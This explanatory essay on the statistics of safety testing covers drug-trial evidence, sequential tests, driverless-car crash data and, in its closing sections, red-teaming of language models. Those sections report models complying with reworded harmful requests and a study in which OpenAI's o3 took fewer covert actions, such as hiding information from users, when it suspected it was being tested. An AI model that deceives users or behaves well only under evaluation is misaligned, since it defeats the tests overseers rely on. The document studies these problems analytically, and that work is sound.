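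Gelman and colleagues also worry about favourable priors. They want companies to state the prior clearly and let reviewers see how much it affects the result. They note that the FDA gives less concrete advice on what counts as success, which is where the costs of the two errors would enter. The law firm Hogan Lovells welcomed the draft in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* (2026), calling it the agency's clearest endorsement yet of Bayesian methods for the main analysis of a drug trial.

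### One trial or two

Since 1997, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a drug on one good trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a related disease or an account of how the drug acts in the body. Robert Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 new approvals were most often based on one study.

In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* explains that the agency could still ask for more if, for example, a drug's mechanism was unclear or the trial measured only a short-term outcome. Makary and Prasad argued that badly designed trials can mislead however many there are. European Pharmaceutical Review's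 *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* also quotes an industry adviser, Deva Puranam, who feared that regulators would mistake outliers for breakthroughs. A second trial guards well against chance, which was Puranam's concern, but poorly against a bad design that both trials share, which was Makary and Prasad's.

*Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Prasad left at the end of April and Makary in May. The acting head, Kyle Diamantas, later wrote that two of their other journal articles, which did not concern the one-trial default, were not FDA policy, according to BioSpace’s *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*.

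In June, the FDA set out its position more formally in a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), and took comments on it until 22 September. The non-binding draft explains how companies can rely on one rigorous trial with confirmatory evidence, which makes single-trial approval easier to plan for. Companies can still run more than one trial, and the draft does not promise that one will always be enough. It also does not make a single trial the explicit default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026).

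The June draft also loosens the 2.5% convention. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA accepts that a result that misses that level may sometimes be good enough, and warns that one that meets it may not be if the drug was unlikely to work in the first place. The decision then takes the base rate into account, as the threshold formula requires.

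Arnold & Porter add that confirmatory evidence must be strong enough to substitute for a second trial. That standard is hard to meet. If one tested drug in ten works, passing a trial with 90% power raises the odds that a drug works from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 1, and passing a second raises them to 144 to 1. After one trial, confirmatory evidence that is four times as likely if the drug works as if it does not would raise the odds only to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. Early trials and biological theory may add even less, because they are often why the drug had a one-in-ten chance of working rather than one in a hundred. If a reviewer has already used them to set the starting odds, they should not count again as confirmation.

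## Gathering more data and knowing when to stop

Independent evidence, such as a well-designed second drug trial, can reduce both false positives and false negatives. But collecting it costs money and delays the decision, so the person deciding also has to judge when to stop.

### How extra readings lower both error rates

One reading of the safety board's score has a standard deviation of 1, and the bell curves for safe and dangerous systems are centred on 0 and 2. If the board averages n independent readings of each system, the chance errors partly cancel and the standard deviation falls to 1/√n. With four readings it is 1/2, so the centres, still at 0 and 2, are now four standard deviations apart instead of two.

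| Readings per system | Distance between the curves | False alarms when misses are 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 standard deviations | 63% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 31% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5% |
| 6 | 4.9 | 0.5% |

The board could also use the extra readings to lower both error rates. With the cutoff halfway between the curves, each rate falls from 16% with one reading to 2.3% with four.

To find how many readings it needs, the board can use the formula

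n = [(z₁ + z₂) / d]²,

where d is the distance between the curves for a single reading, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the tolerated rates of false alarms and misses. The value of z is 1.64 for a rate of 5%, 2.33 for 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. For 1% of each error the board needs 5.4 readings, which means six in practice. For 0.1% of each it needs ten, so a tenfold cut in both error rates takes less than twice the data. The distance d matters more because the formula squares it. If the curves were only 0.2 standard deviations apart, the board would need 541 readings to reach 1% of each error, and it might do better to buy a more accurate instrument.

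The formula also assumes that the readings are independent. Suppose a quarter of the variance comes from an error that all readings of the same system share, such as one caused by the temperature on the day of the test. With misses held at 1%, four readings then give a false alarm rate of 24%, compared with 5% for four independent readings. Even an unlimited number of readings could not bring the rate below 5%.

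### What a test is worth

The value of information is the amount by which a test reduces expected cost, before subtracting the cost of running the test. The board's original pass-or-fail test flags 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Suppose again that 2% of systems are dangerous and L is 100, with all costs in units of one false positive.

Without the test, releasing a system has an expected cost of 0.02 × 100 = 2, and holding it back has an expected cost of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. The board would therefore hold back every system. With the test, it holds back the flagged systems and releases the rest, at an expected cost of

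0.98 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.098 + 0.2 = 0.298.

The test is worth 0.98 − 0.298, or about 0.68 per system. A perfect test would be worth 0.98, so this fairly crude one has about 70% of that value.

The value depends heavily on what the board believed beforehand.

| Base rate of danger | Best choice without the test | Its cost | Cost if the board follows the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
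| 0.1% | Release | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 1% | Hold back | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 2% | Hold back | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 4% | Hold back | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 10% | Hold back | 0.90 | 1.09 | 0 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, a flag raises the probability of danger to only 0.9%, just below the threshold of 1%, so the board should release the system whatever the result. At 10%, an unflagged system still has a 1.2% probability of being dangerous, so the board should hold it back whatever the result. The test is equally accurate in every row, but in these two it cannot change the decision, so the board should not pay for it. An engineer deciding which systems to repair might still find it useful.

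A repeat test can be worthless for the same reason. A flagged system has a 15.5% probability of being dangerous. If an independent repeat does not flag it, the two results cancel and the probability returns to 2%, which is still too high for release, so a single repeat has no value. But two repeats that both fail to flag the system would lower the probability to 0.2%, and the option of two repeats is worth about 0.53 per flagged system. A board that considered only the value of the next test would stop too soon.

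### Wald's sequential test

The board does not have to fix the number of tests in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for collecting evidence one item at a time until there is enough to choose between two courses of action. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), he explains that the investigator decides how much risk of each error to accept, and the rule then determines when to stop and which action to choose.

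The board starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the ratio for each new result. If the running ratio reaches an upper boundary, B, the board stops testing and holds the system back. If it falls to a lower boundary, A, the board stops testing and releases the system. While the ratio is between A and B, the board takes another reading.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* derives the boundaries from the error rates. Every series of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. The chance of holding back a dangerous system must therefore be at least B times the chance of holding back a safe one. Similar reasoning applies at the lower boundary. If the ratio lands exactly on a boundary when the test stops,

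B = (1 − miss rate) / false alarm rate, and A = miss rate / (1 − false alarm rate).

If the target rate for each type of error is 1%, the boundaries are 99 and 1/99. A board that tolerated 10% false alarms but only 0.1% misses would use about 10 and 1/900, so it would demand far stronger evidence to release a system than to hold it back. The formulas don't include the base rate or L, so the board has to take them into account when it chooses the target error rates.

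With the pass-or-fail test, each flag multiplies the ratio by 9 and each clear result divides it by 9. Suppose the board stops as soon as either kind of result leads by two, which puts the boundaries at 81 and 1/81. The first two tests are both right with probability 0.81 and both wrong with probability 0.01, so they agree 82% of the time. If they disagree, they cancel out and the board starts again. The board needs 2 / 0.82, or about 2.4, tests on average, and it is wrong in 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%, of cases. A board that fixed the number of tests in advance and went with the majority would need five to do as well, because three would leave an error rate of 2.8%.

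At the board's costs, the sequential rule cuts the expected cost of errors per system from 0.298 to about 0.036. It takes 1.4 more tests on average than testing once, so it is better if a test costs less than about 0.18.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates as low, whichever hypothesis is true. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculate how many observations it saves compared with a fixed sample when each reading is weak evidence. If the two target error rates are equal, the average saving is always between 36% and 75%. It is 51% at error rates of 5% and 58% at 1%, and reaches 70% only when the error rates fall to about 2 in 10 million.

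Their formulas give the following numbers of readings for bell curves 0.2 standard deviations apart.

| False alarms | Misses | Fixed sample | Sequential average, safe system | Sequential average, dangerous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 271 | 132 | 132 |
| 1% | 1% | 541 | 225 | 225 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 478 | 295 | 115 |

The last row is closest to what a safety board wants. The sequential test needs 76% fewer readings for dangerous systems but only 38% fewer for safe ones, which are the great majority. Doerks and colleagues show that when both target error rates are tiny and one is far smaller than the other, the saving can almost disappear for one kind of system.

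Wald's test can also be slow when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. If the brakes are slightly faulty, the running ratio can stay between the boundaries for a long time because the readings don't consistently favour "safe" or "dangerous". At target error rates of 0.1%, with the same weak readings, a fixed sample takes 955 readings. The sequential test takes 345 on average if the system fits either hypothesis, but 1,193 if the fault is exactly halfway between them, so the board does the most testing on the systems for which a mistake matters least.

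According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, manufacturers used the method for quality control during the Second World War, but it never became common in clinical trials, possibly because a trial with an in-between result might never end. With independent readings, the test is in fact certain to stop eventually, but a hospital would have to plan its staff and budget without knowing when. A board can set a maximum number of readings if it accepts slightly higher error rates.

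### Errors from looking repeatedly

Doctors running a large trial have good reasons to look at the results before it ends. If the drug is harming people, they can stop giving it, and if it clearly works, they can offer it to everyone sooner. But a researcher who applies an ordinary 5% test at every look, and stops at the first significant result, will have a Type I error rate far above 5%. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the chance that such a researcher will find at least one significant difference between two equally good treatments.

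| Looks at the data | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The measured difference between the treatments varies by chance, and each look is another opportunity to find an extreme value. With no limit on the number of looks, a false finding is certain. Wald's test avoids this problem, although it involves a look after every reading, because its boundaries allow for repeated looks. The chance that the running ratio for a safe system will ever reach 99 is at most 1 in 99, however long the board continues.

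Medical statisticians usually plan a few looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* describes two common schemes. Pocock's uses the same stricter significance level at every look, about 1.6% for five looks. O'Brien and Fleming's is strictest at the start. With five looks, the level is about 0.1% at the second and about 4% at the last, so a trial that runs to its planned end loses very little. Strict early levels are also useful because, as *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* warns, results from the first patients are unstable.

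Retesting until the system passes is the more dangerous version for a safety board. The board's test misses 10% of dangerous systems. If a manufacturer can resubmit a flagged system and needs only one clear result, a dangerous system has a 41% chance of passing within five attempts and a 65% chance within ten. The board can prevent this by counting every result. Four flags followed by one clear result still give a likelihood ratio of 9³, or 729, in favour of the system being dangerous.

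### What waiting costs

People go without a useful product while it is being tested. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compares allowing driverless cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. It estimates that, over the long term, waiting would not save lives under any of the conditions considered, and under some would lead to more than half a million additional deaths.

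RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios in detail.

| | Release when 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US miles driven by such cars | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves lives mainly by bringing forward the time when much safer cars drive most of the miles. The first cars, which are only slightly safer than people, contribute very little. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had driven 1% of the miles that year, they would have saved about 37 lives. Cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would have saved about 26,600. RAND's press release, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017),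 gives estimates that fit this pattern, with thousands of lives saved over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

The result thus depends on whether early sales speed up later improvement. Kalra and Groves assumed that the software learns mostly from miles on the road, so cars improve faster once many people own them. They acknowledged that waiting would cause few or no extra deaths if the cars could improve quickly without wide use, but thought this implausible. The case for early release is weaker if the software can learn nearly as much from simulators and small test fleets. The model cannot settle whether it can. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user specifies how fast the cars improve and how fast people adopt them, and the model calculates the resulting deaths. Agreement across 500 scenarios means that the conclusion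 holds for many combinations of inputs, but it does not show how likely those inputs are.

Early release could also slow adoption down. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best policy probably lay somewhere between the two extremes. On the figures above, a backlash that delayed the mature stage by one year would cost as many lives as the first cars would save in about 700 years at their initial rate. So even someone who cares only about the number of deaths has reason to be strict about the first cars. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles. RAND states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report.)

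The policy also requires someone to know that the cars are 10% safer, and RAND concedes that there is no accepted way to measure this. Fatal crashes are too rare to measure their rate from a small fleet. A lower death rate per mile also doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. If cars that are 10% safer lead people to travel 15% further, deaths rise by 3.5%.

The safety engineer Phil Koopman objects to judging driverless cars by total deaths alone. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines that they cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject such cars, and he would make a lower death rate one of several minimum requirements, along with obeying road rules and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. Rejecting the cars would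 be hard to defend if the only alternative were 40,000 deaths a year. But a manufacturer that knew of such a clear pattern could probably fix it quickly, in which case few lives would be lost by delaying the cars until it did.

### Releasing in stages

A company can also learn by releasing a product to a few users first. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimates that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover enough miles without a death to demonstrate their safety, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, has expanded in steps. According to IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, Waymo reported 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. It started in San Francisco with 70,000 miles in 2022 and reached 13.5 million in 2024. Other companies publish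 little or nothing about their mileage, and no national rule requires them to, so outsiders often cannot calculate their crash rates.

Suppose a railway fits the board's new brakes to 1% of its trains for a few months. As before, the brakes have a 2% chance of being dangerous, and full release of dangerous brakes would do 100 units of harm. On 1% of the trains they do one unit, and the trial reveals the fault nine times in ten. If the brakes are safe, the delay to the other trains costs 0.05 units. The expected cost is

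0.02 × (1 + 0.1 × 99) + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.27,

compared with 0.98 for holding the brakes back and 2 for fitting them to every train at once.

The advantage comes from keeping the harm small while the railway learns. A small trial can't do this if the first failure does all the harm wherever it happens, as the escape of a contagious virus might. The expected cost is then 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 2.05, which is slightly more than the cost of immediate full release and more than twice the cost of holding back. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, raises a related difficulty about AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It may be impossible to get firm evidence of how much such AI helps until it exists, and by then the risk may already be serious.

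A short trial also misses harm that takes years to appear. If a chemical causes cancer after 20 years, two years of limited sales won't reveal it. Evidence from one stage may also not carry over to the next. Koopman points out that every software update, change of equipment or new operating area can make earlier crash data a poorer guide, so a million safe miles in sunny Phoenix are weaker evidence of how safely a later version of the software will drive in snow.

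Whether a decision can be reversed also affects L. Suppose a product would be useful for 20 years and a decisive test result will arrive in one. Holding back a safe product until then loses only a twentieth of its total benefit. If releasing a dangerous product cannot be undone, a false negative does as much harm as before, so L rises from 100 to 2,000 and the threshold falls from 1% to 0.05%. But if the company could withdraw the product after a year, preventing the other 19 years of harm, the harm from a false negative also falls to a twentieth and the threshold stays at 1%. Both calculations assume that the result arrives, but if nobody is running the test, a temporary refusal can last the full 20 years.

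## What tests without a failure prove

How much a safety test without failures proves depends on how many trials it contains and how rare the feared failure is. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses will get through 1,000 uses without a failure about nine times in ten, so a test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose a train's brakes fail with probability p at each stop, and the stops are independent. The chance of n stops in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run, set this chance at 5%:

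(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After 1,000 stops without a failure, the railway can be 95% confident that the brakes fail in fewer than 3 stops per 1,000. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this rule for doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

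If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below 3/n also depends on what the railway believed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. It would be close to 95% if the railway had considered every failure rate equally likely, but a railway with good reason to distrust the brakes would need a longer run to reach the same confidence.

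After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, 4.6/n at 99% and 0.7/n at 50%. At 95% confidence, one failure in the n tests raises the bound to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

### One failure in a billion hours

The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure, derived from accident rates, is one per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 34 years for ten thousand units, and a change to the software could mean restarting the test.

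Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*: a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single unit that just met it would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten units, and with ten running at once, the first failure would still take 114,000 years on average.

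Engineers can try to shorten the testing time by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the fall in the failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six programs. The last fault that testers had to find would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. Running the tests faster than real time can help a great deal if the system receives few inputs. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to 1.3 years. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so their testers have no idle time to skip.

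Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using degrees of belief. For an observer who starts with no useful opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with t₀ clean hours behind it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 clean hours, it has a 99% chance of surviving another ten hours but only a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. After a 1,000-hour test, an engineer can reasonably expect a million hours only if there were strong grounds for expecting them before the test.

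Those grounds could come from the way the software was made, but here too the evidence is usually weak. If a development method has produced an adequate system in all eight of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it a 90% chance of succeeding in the ninth. Having separate teams write two versions of a program also helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. An input that makes one version fail is probably a hard one, so it is more likely to make the other fail too. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its formal description, but the description may be wrong about the world.

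Levy and Perl write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been blamed on a failure in software certified under DO-178, the aviation standard. This record is reassuring, but airlines accumulated most of the flight hours behind it after the software was certified. The claim also depends on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified when it pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

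*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) looks back on the two researchers' earlier work and judges its basic message still valid. It argues that the numerical limit depends on the system and the available evidence, so no single limit applies to all software. If a requirement exceeds that limit, the authorities can refuse to use the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly set a weaker requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk.

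### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, so the same test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles without one.

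A test that allows no deaths is hard to pass, even for cars that deserve to.

| True death rate compared with human drivers | Chance of no deaths in 275 million miles |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| 20% lower | 9% |
| 50% lower | 22% |
| 90% lower | 74% |

A regulator who required a test with no deaths would reject 78% of car designs that halved the death rate. To detect smaller improvements, the regulator has to allow some deaths during the test and require many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement, with a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover that distance.

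Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on a statistical distribution unsuited to low crash counts. This matters little for the 11 billion figure, because about 100 people would die over that distance, enough for the approximation to work well. It matters more for very safe cars, but there the approximation underestimates the miles needed. For cars 90% safer than human drivers, it gives about 70 million miles, while the rule of three requires 275 million even with a perfect record.

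### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the 2016 calculation. But the record includes a fatal crash. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off.

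Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human death rate also includes deaths that were someone else's fault. With one death, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 4.7 / 271 million miles, or about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, and any other death would raise it. The human rate is 1.09, which is below that bound, so the count of deaths does not yet show that Waymo's cars are safer.

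The evidence on less severe crashes is much stronger. The numbers of crashes below follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | about 435 | about 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Even if Waymo was lucky to have only three serious crashes, its long-run average for this distance is probably below eight, and eight would still be about 87% fewer than expected. Waymo calculates the expected numbers from human drivers' crash rates on surface streets. It counts its own crashes regardless of fault and times its updates to match the reports that companies must file with the federal safety regulator.

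IIHS, the insurers' institute, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. Waymo has to report bumps that an ordinary driver would never report to the police, so the researchers read the federal reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard. On this measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

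TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) lists some limits of the comparison. Waymo's cars kept to slower streets and avoided highways, and the human drivers included drunk ones. Including drunk drivers is fair when a robotaxi takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk, but not when it replaces a sober taxi driver. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

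A reader who accepts all these criticisms can still conclude that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people on the streets where they drive. Extending the conclusion to deaths requires assuming that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths to a similar extent. This is plausible for ordinary collisions, but it could fail if the software had a rare fault that made the car do something lethal, such as driving at full speed into a construction site. Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how the cars handle freeway construction.

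### Harmful answers from language models

Companies test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by asking them for things a safe model should refuse to provide, such as instructions for making a weapon. This is part of what the industry calls red teaming. In the preprint *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), a researcher at a security firm, works out how much a test without failures shows about a model's safety.

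AdvBench, a widely used public collection, has 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a model that received a million similar requests a day would give about 5,700 harmful answers a day.

Whether the result justifies release depends on the prior odds and the cost ratio L. Kaur compares two possibilities, that the model gives harmful answers at a feared rate and that it gives them at an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

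[(1 − feared rate) / (1 − acceptable rate)]ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 100 and that the model is initially as likely to be dangerous as safe. Releasing it is the better choice if the clean result has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/100, meaning that a dangerous model is at most 1/100 as likely as a safe one to produce that result.

| Feared rate | Prompts needed, all without a harmful answer |
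|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, enough for the first row but not the others. If the feared failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a result with no failures on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, which lowers the probability of danger only from 50% to about 44%.

A test that finds no failures is strong evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. If the feared rate of harmful answers is 1 in 100, even one harmful answer in 520 favors the acceptable rate over the feared one, because a model at the feared rate would give about five.

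### What counts as acceptable

These numbers depend on setting the acceptable rate at half the feared rate. With a feared rate of 1 in 100, other acceptable rates give the following numbers.

| Acceptable rate, as a share of the feared rate | Prompts needed | Chance that an acceptable model gives no harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 4,562 | almost 0% |
| 1/2 | 915 | 1% |
| 1/10 | 509 | 60% |
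| 0 | 459 | 100% |

The number of prompts falls from 915 to 509 when the acceptable rate is a tenth of the feared one, because a clean result then distinguishes the two rates more clearly. The last column matters more in practice, because a model that gives harmful answers to 1 in 200 prompts is acceptable in the second row but has only a 1% chance of getting through 915 prompts without giving one. A company that required a clean result would hold back nearly every such model.

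A better test would use more prompts and tolerate some harmful answers. With 6,000 prompts, up to 36 harmful answers would still give a likelihood ratio below 1/100, and a model at the acceptable rate would pass almost nine times in ten. Requiring zero harmful answers makes sense only if a safe model would almost never give one during the test.

Computers can run 92,097 prompts fairly cheaply, but a person or program also has to judge the answers. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap simulation had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the test itself could be trusted. If an automatic grader misses a fifth of harmful answers, the upper bound on their rate after 520 clean results rises from 0.57% to 0.72%. If it misses every harmful answer in a language it handles poorly, the test provides no bound for that language.

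### Prompts that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes independent trials. But people who write test prompts often take one request and vary its wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of prompts in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between the results within a group. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective number of independent ones.

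Suppose 520 prompts consist of 52 requests in ten versions each, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the test provides about as much information as 274 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If the prompts were in groups of 25 instead, the design effect would be 3.4 and the bound about 2%. Kaur calls this a first-order approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the correlation is large.

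Writing more versions of the same requests soon stops helping. With ρ at 0.1, 52 requests can never give more information than 520 independent prompts, however many versions the testers write. Testers can keep raising this limit by adding new kinds of request.

Sampling several answers to each prompt causes the same problem. Anthropic reported that on 4 of 328 test prompts, its Claude 2 model gave an answer judged more harmful than a fixed example of a refusal. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. As Kaur points out, Anthropic did not say how many of those answers were judged more harmful than the refusal, so nobody can work out how often a user would receive one.

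### Tests unlike real use

A bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public collection, HarmBench, with 9,089 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. On a scale of similarity in wording and meaning, prompts within the collections scored about 0.18 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real requests.

That comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the tests are meant to resemble attacks and most real users are not trying to cause harm. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

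Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after trivial changes in wording. A model that refuses all 520 prompts as written may therefore answer some of them in another form, such as a past-tense question or a coded message.

Attackers also search for prompts that work rather than choosing them at random. If one in 10,000 versions of a request gets a harmful answer, a user who asks once is very unlikely to see it. But an attacker can use a computer to try thousands of versions, then share the one that works. When a single success is enough to cause harm, it is more useful to measure how much effort an attacker needs, and a low failure rate on a fixed list of prompts is a poor measure of that effort.

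### Models that recognise a test

Unlike brakes, a language model may be able to tell when it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by the area under the error curve, which statisticians call the ROC curve. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline and 0.5 for guessing.

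Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, found that it can. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the model took fewer covert actions if it thought it was being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

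Even a small chance of this kind of behaviour can limit what a clean test proves. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model would recognise every test prompt and answer harmlessly. A dangerous model then has at least a 5% chance of a clean result, however many prompts the testers use. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot fall below 0.05, and if the testers start from even odds, the probability of danger stays above 4.7%. With L at 100 the threshold is about 1%, so adding more prompts cannot bring the probability low enough to meet it.

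The blocked pipe that disabled every pressure sensor at once had the same effect. More prompts of the same kind do not help, but a test whose result the model cannot change by behaving well only when tested might. For instance, testers could make the prompts indistinguishable from real use, or examine the model's internal workings instead of its answers.

### Better tests rather than larger ones

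A test can also be worth more if it separates safe from dangerous models better. Suppose an expert spends a week trying to get harmful answers from a model, adapting each attempt to the last, and such campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If a campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9, the same as for an unflagged braking system. Three independent campaigns that all fail give 1/729, which easily meets the 1/100 standard.

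Kaur uses the same made-up rates to show how much it matters that a test can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. One failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the feared rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, a failure would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.1 / 0.15, or 2/3, and it would take 12 failed campaigns to meet the standard. If a company reports only how often its red team breaks dangerous models, readers can't tell how much evidence a failed campaign provides.

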